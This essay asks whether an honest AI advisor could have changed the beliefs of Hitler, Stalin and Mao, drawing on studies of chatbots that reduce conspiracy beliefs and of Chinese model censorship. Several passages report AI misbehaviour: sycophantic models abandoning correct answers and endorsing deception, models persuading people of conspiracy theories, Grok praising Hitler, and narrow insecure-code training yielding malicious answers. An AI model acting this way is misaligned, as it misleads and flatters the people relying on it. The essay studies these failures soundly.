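Hitler, Stalin and Mao all acted on false beliefs. An AI advisor with knowledge beyond any human expert's could have told them so, but whether this would have saved anyone depends on how much of their violence came from factual mistakes and how much from their values.

### Facts and values

Fanatical doctrines combine factual premises, which evidence can support or undermine, with values, which are views about what matters. A man may believe that Jews are plotting to destroy Germany and that Germany's survival justifies any killing. If he gives up the first belief, the second no longer gives him a reason to harm Jews.

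| Doctrine | A factual premise | A value | What an accurate advisor could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazism | Jews caused Germany's defeat in 1918 | Germans owe nothing to people of other races | The army was losing at the front, and General Ludendorff himself demanded an armistice |
| Stalinism | Former kulaks and party rivals were organising sabotage for foreign powers | Building communism matters more than any person's life | Many of the alleged plots could not have happened |
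| Maoism | Close planting and mass enthusiasm could multiply harvests | The revolution must continue whatever it costs | Crowded seedlings compete for light and food, and many die |
| Islamic State | Yazidis worship the devil | Obeying God's law matters more than anyone's freedom | Yazidis do not regard the angel they revere as evil |

An advisor could refute the Nazi and Maoist premises most easily. Stalin's premise would be harder to refute, because nobody can prove that no plot exists. At the Moscow show trial of 1936, one defendant confessed to meeting Trotsky's son four years earlier at the Hotel Bristol in Copenhagen. The hotel had not existed since 1917. An AI system could have found this mistake in seconds, but someone convinced of the conspiracy could answer that the plotters had met somewhere else.

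Correcting the Islamic State's claim that Yazidis worship the devil would not have been enough to protect them, since the group also thought it could enslave other pagans. That view depended on a claim about God's will, which evidence cannot settle. In September 2014, more than 120 Muslim scholars told Baghdadi in an open letter that Islam forbids bringing back slavery. An advisor could have shown him that most scholars disagreed, but he already knew that and did not accept their authority.

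None of this is a remedy for sadism. A sadist wants his victim to suffer, and may know that the victim is innocent. Better information might take away his excuse, which could matter if he needs one to live with himself, but it could also help him hurt people more effectively.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many fanatical premises are conspiracy theories, and psychologists have tested whether AI can weaken belief in those. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, summarised the theory, and participants rated their belief in the summary from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it 50 or higher continued. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took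 about eight minutes, and responded to each person's own reasons. A control group talked to it about something unrelated.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. This was a drop of about a fifth from the starting level. In the first experiment, the researchers found no significant rebound when they asked again after ten days and two months. Immediately after the conversation, 27 per cent of the people who had discussed their theory rated it below 50, so nearly three-quarters still leaned towards it or were undecided. Among people who considered the theory most important to their view of the world, a group that would presumably include fanatics, the effect was only about 6 points, with a confidence interval from nearly zero to 11.

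In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the study, which Phelan reproduces in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which they released that September, has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The conclusion remains that belief fell by about 20 per cent and stayed lower for two months, although the exact estimates above come from the original article. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

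The closest test of a Nazi premise is *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In January 2025 the researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than a message that simply called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. About half of the change remained a month later.

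The conversations did not make participants as a whole think better of Jews, but most were not especially hostile to begin with. Among the 266 who had rated Jews unfavourably at the start, favourability rose by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. So correcting a factual belief can sometimes reduce hostility, though the conversations worked less well on the most antisemitic participants.

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with a language model could weaken newer conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They ran each experiment within eleven days of the attack. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with the control group, roughly half the earlier effect. The Kirk conversations did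 not change support for political violence, which was about 12 out of 100 with or without them. People who had discussed the Trump attack were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on his life two months later, but the Kirk conversations had no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting that autumn.

The results for recent events probably apply better to a dictator's suspicions than the results for old theories do. When Stalin read a report of a derailed train, there may have been little reliable information about the cause. Few facts were available about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI gave fewer factual arguments than it did about well-known theories. It spent more time asking questions and advising people to wait for evidence. An impatient ruler might find such advice useless.

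### Why the conversations work

An AI's facts seem to matter more than its charm in changing people's beliefs. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversations in eight ways and found that most of the changes made little difference. Costello, Rabb and colleagues conclude from this work that the key ingredient was relevant evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI claims checked from the 2024 study as true and none as false.

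But the facts have to address the believer's own reasons. In the Trump experiment, a list of known facts lowered belief by only about a point more than the unrelated conversation did, while the debunking conversation lowered it by seven. Believers' reasons vary too much for a leaflet to address them all. Rabb and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory, which holds that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, were each made by only one participant.

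### The same skill can spread falsehood

AI can also make people believe false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. A version without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The standard version, with safeguards, was about as persuasive in both directions as the version without them.

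Some results are more encouraging for an honest advisor. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against them. A second conversation that corrected the model's false claims more than reversed the increase in belief. Of four newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. Developers can therefore build a model that resists spreading falsehoods, but a ruler's engineers could choose not to build one.

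Accurate statements can also mislead. Even the model restricted to accurate arguments persuaded some people by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out their context. Soviet propagandists could have done the same with real industrial accidents.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary political arguments between AI models and 76,977 British adults. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when the newest version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. However, the falsehoods do not seem to explain the persuasion, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate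 without making it more persuasive. An honest advisor would therefore not necessarily be at a disadvantage.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, even when the debaters chose the subject and prepared in advance. An advisor that argues this well could be more persuasive than most human courtiers. Much of the AI systems' advantage in the study came from speed. After coaching, skilled humans could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length.

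### The ruler, his officials and the population

In June 1941 Stalin dismissed an accurate report from an agent in the German air force that an attack could come at any moment, writing on it that the agent was a "disinformer". An AI advisor might have explained the evidence more patiently than a frightened intelligence chief, but Stalin could have suspected that foreigners had tampered with the AI. In both the 2024 study and the later one on promoting conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more also changed their minds more, so a ruler who suspects everyone would probably be among the hardest to persuade.

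Officials' fear of reporting bad news is a different problem, and AI could do more about it. In China's famine, local leaders reported huge harvests because the truth could have ended their careers. According to Li Zhisui, officials had peasants move rice plants from distant fields to the land beside Mao's railway line so he would see rich crops. Software that estimated harvests from satellite images could have checked the fields Mao didn't visit and sent its estimates straight to him, without relying on officials who feared for their careers.

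Mao could still have rejected the estimate, as he rejected Peng Dehuai's criticism at Lushan. Officials might also falsify the records that a system relied on, or adjust the system to protect their jobs. But Mao did change course when the report from Xinyang reached him in 1960, so honest reports a year earlier might have saved many lives. Honest reports would help prevent only harms that a ruler does not want. Better information about who opposed him would have helped Stalin kill more of his actual opponents.

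An official who talked privately with an honest AI might stop believing in the doctrine, but many officials have never acted out of belief. A Soviet policeman who already knew the confessions were false would have learned nothing new from it, and he would still have had a quota to meet.

Persuading the population would probably help most before a movement takes power. The Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932. If a quarter of their voters had changed their minds, they would have won about 28 per cent. That is only an illustration, since many people voted for the Nazis because they were unemployed or afraid of communism, and giving up one conspiracy theory would not have changed those reasons. Once in power, a regime needs fairly few willing killers, and its secret police can punish people who say what they have learned.

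People also have to be willing to talk to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would hold long political discussions with one outside a paid study. Rabb and colleagues warn that a believer might think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy.

### The ruler chooses his advisor

A dictator who dislikes his AI's answers can replace the AI or have his engineers train it to agree with him. He could sincerely regard a model that contradicted his doctrine as faulty, so he would not have to admit that he wanted flattery.

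China already makes developers fit their models to official politics. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should draw up at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then test it on a random sample of at least 300 from each set. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether.

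Tests by outsiders suggest such rules have an effect. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu refused about a third of the questions, while those from OpenAI and Meta refused very few. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The Center belongs to a government that competes with China, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with its finding.

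Outsiders can sometimes undo the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. It could do this because DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to download and modify. A dictator would probably not allow his subjects to do the same. Developers can also retrain a model to make it less truthful, and sometimes they need only change its instructions. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after its developer, xAI, changed its instructions.

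Even without censorship, a model may tell its user what he wants to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. That year Aaron Fanous and colleagues measured this tendency, called sycophancy, by disputing models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, but in about 15 per cent of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

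Sycophancy also affects advice about right and wrong. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving someone. People who got flattering answers about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also trusted the flattering model more, which gives developers a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

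Similarly, in the 2026 experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, the unsafeguarded version of GPT-4o got higher ratings for argument strength from participants whose suspicions it supported than from those it contradicted. Trust in AI also rose more in the first group, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37 in the second. The difference is small, but a ruler who tried both kinds of advisor might well keep the one that confirmed his fears.

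### Would a fanatic who knew everything change his mind?

An AI system could try to serve what a ruler would want after learning more and reflecting, rather than what he wants now. This approach is called preference idealization. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were".

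That last condition is a problem if the person is a fanatic, because he may wish to be more steadfast. Duch had doubts when the Khmer Rouge began killing people he trusted, and he responded by working harder. If an AI had offered to make him the man he wanted to be, he might have asked it to remove the doubts. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors warn that fanatics may endorse their existing values even after idealization. They think a true fanatic considers doubt evil, not just mistaken, so he would resist the reflection that is supposed to improve him.

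One counterargument is that a fanatic's wish to be steadfast usually depends on a factual belief. A Nazi wants to resist doubt because he thinks the doctrine is true and doubt would lead him astray. If he fully understood that no Jewish conspiracy existed, he would have much less reason to want to stay loyal to the doctrine. It would then matter a great deal whether an AI advisor informed him before asking what kind of person he wanted to be. If it did, he might choose to be different. If it made him steadfast first, he might never accept the information, and if he had already locked in his values, learning the truth later might make no difference.

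Some convinced believers change. Solzhenitsyn was a Marxist when the police arrested him in 1945, and he lost his faith in Marxism while he was in the camps. Althaus and co-authors write that many fanatics are capable of reform. But Molotov lived for thirty years after Khrushchev exposed Stalin's crimes, and he kept defending the terror. He had taken part in it, so admitting that it was wrong would have meant condemning himself. A ruler responsible for millions of deaths might have the same reason to keep his beliefs, even if AI advisors told him the truth.

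Some values might also persist no matter how much a person learns. The SS motto was "My honour is loyalty", and a man who prized loyalty above everything could stay loyal to a cause he knew was mistaken. Some respondents to the punishment survey might still think a murderer should suffer for ever even if they knew everything about his childhood.

The experiments cannot settle this, because idealization imagines someone who knows all the relevant facts and has reflected on them for as long as he needs, whereas participants talked to a chatbot for only eight minutes. Still, their partial changes of mind make it hard to believe that facts never matter to people with strong convictions. From this evidence, I think rulers whose hatred depends on a false accusation might change, while those who value domination or punishment for its own sake probably would not.

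### Accurate about weapons, wrong about people

Althaus and co-authors argue that a regime could use advanced AI well without letting it tell the truth on every subject, because regimes can confine accurate thinking to weapons and industry. Stalin's treatment of science is an example. In 1948 he backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists who disagreed lost their jobs. The following year, party philosophers were preparing a similar attack on modern physics, but the regime called it off, and Stalin reportedly said that he could always shoot the physicists later. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the physicists had warned that there would be no atomic bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics.

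AI developers also seem able to limit a model's accuracy to certain subjects. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were good at mathematics and programming, though they avoided questions about Tiananmen. But when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o in 2025 to write insecure code without warning the user, the model also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. A regime that trained a model to lie about its enemies might therefore make it less reliable on other subjects.

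War planning would be harder than physics to separate from doctrine. Hitler expected the Soviet Union to collapse within months, partly because he thought Slavs were inferior and Jews ran the state. An AI that shared these beliefs would have given him the same bad forecast. To get a better one, he would have had to let it contradict his racial theory, at least in private. He could then have used its estimate of Soviet strength to plan a more effective invasion while still believing that the people he invaded were subhuman.
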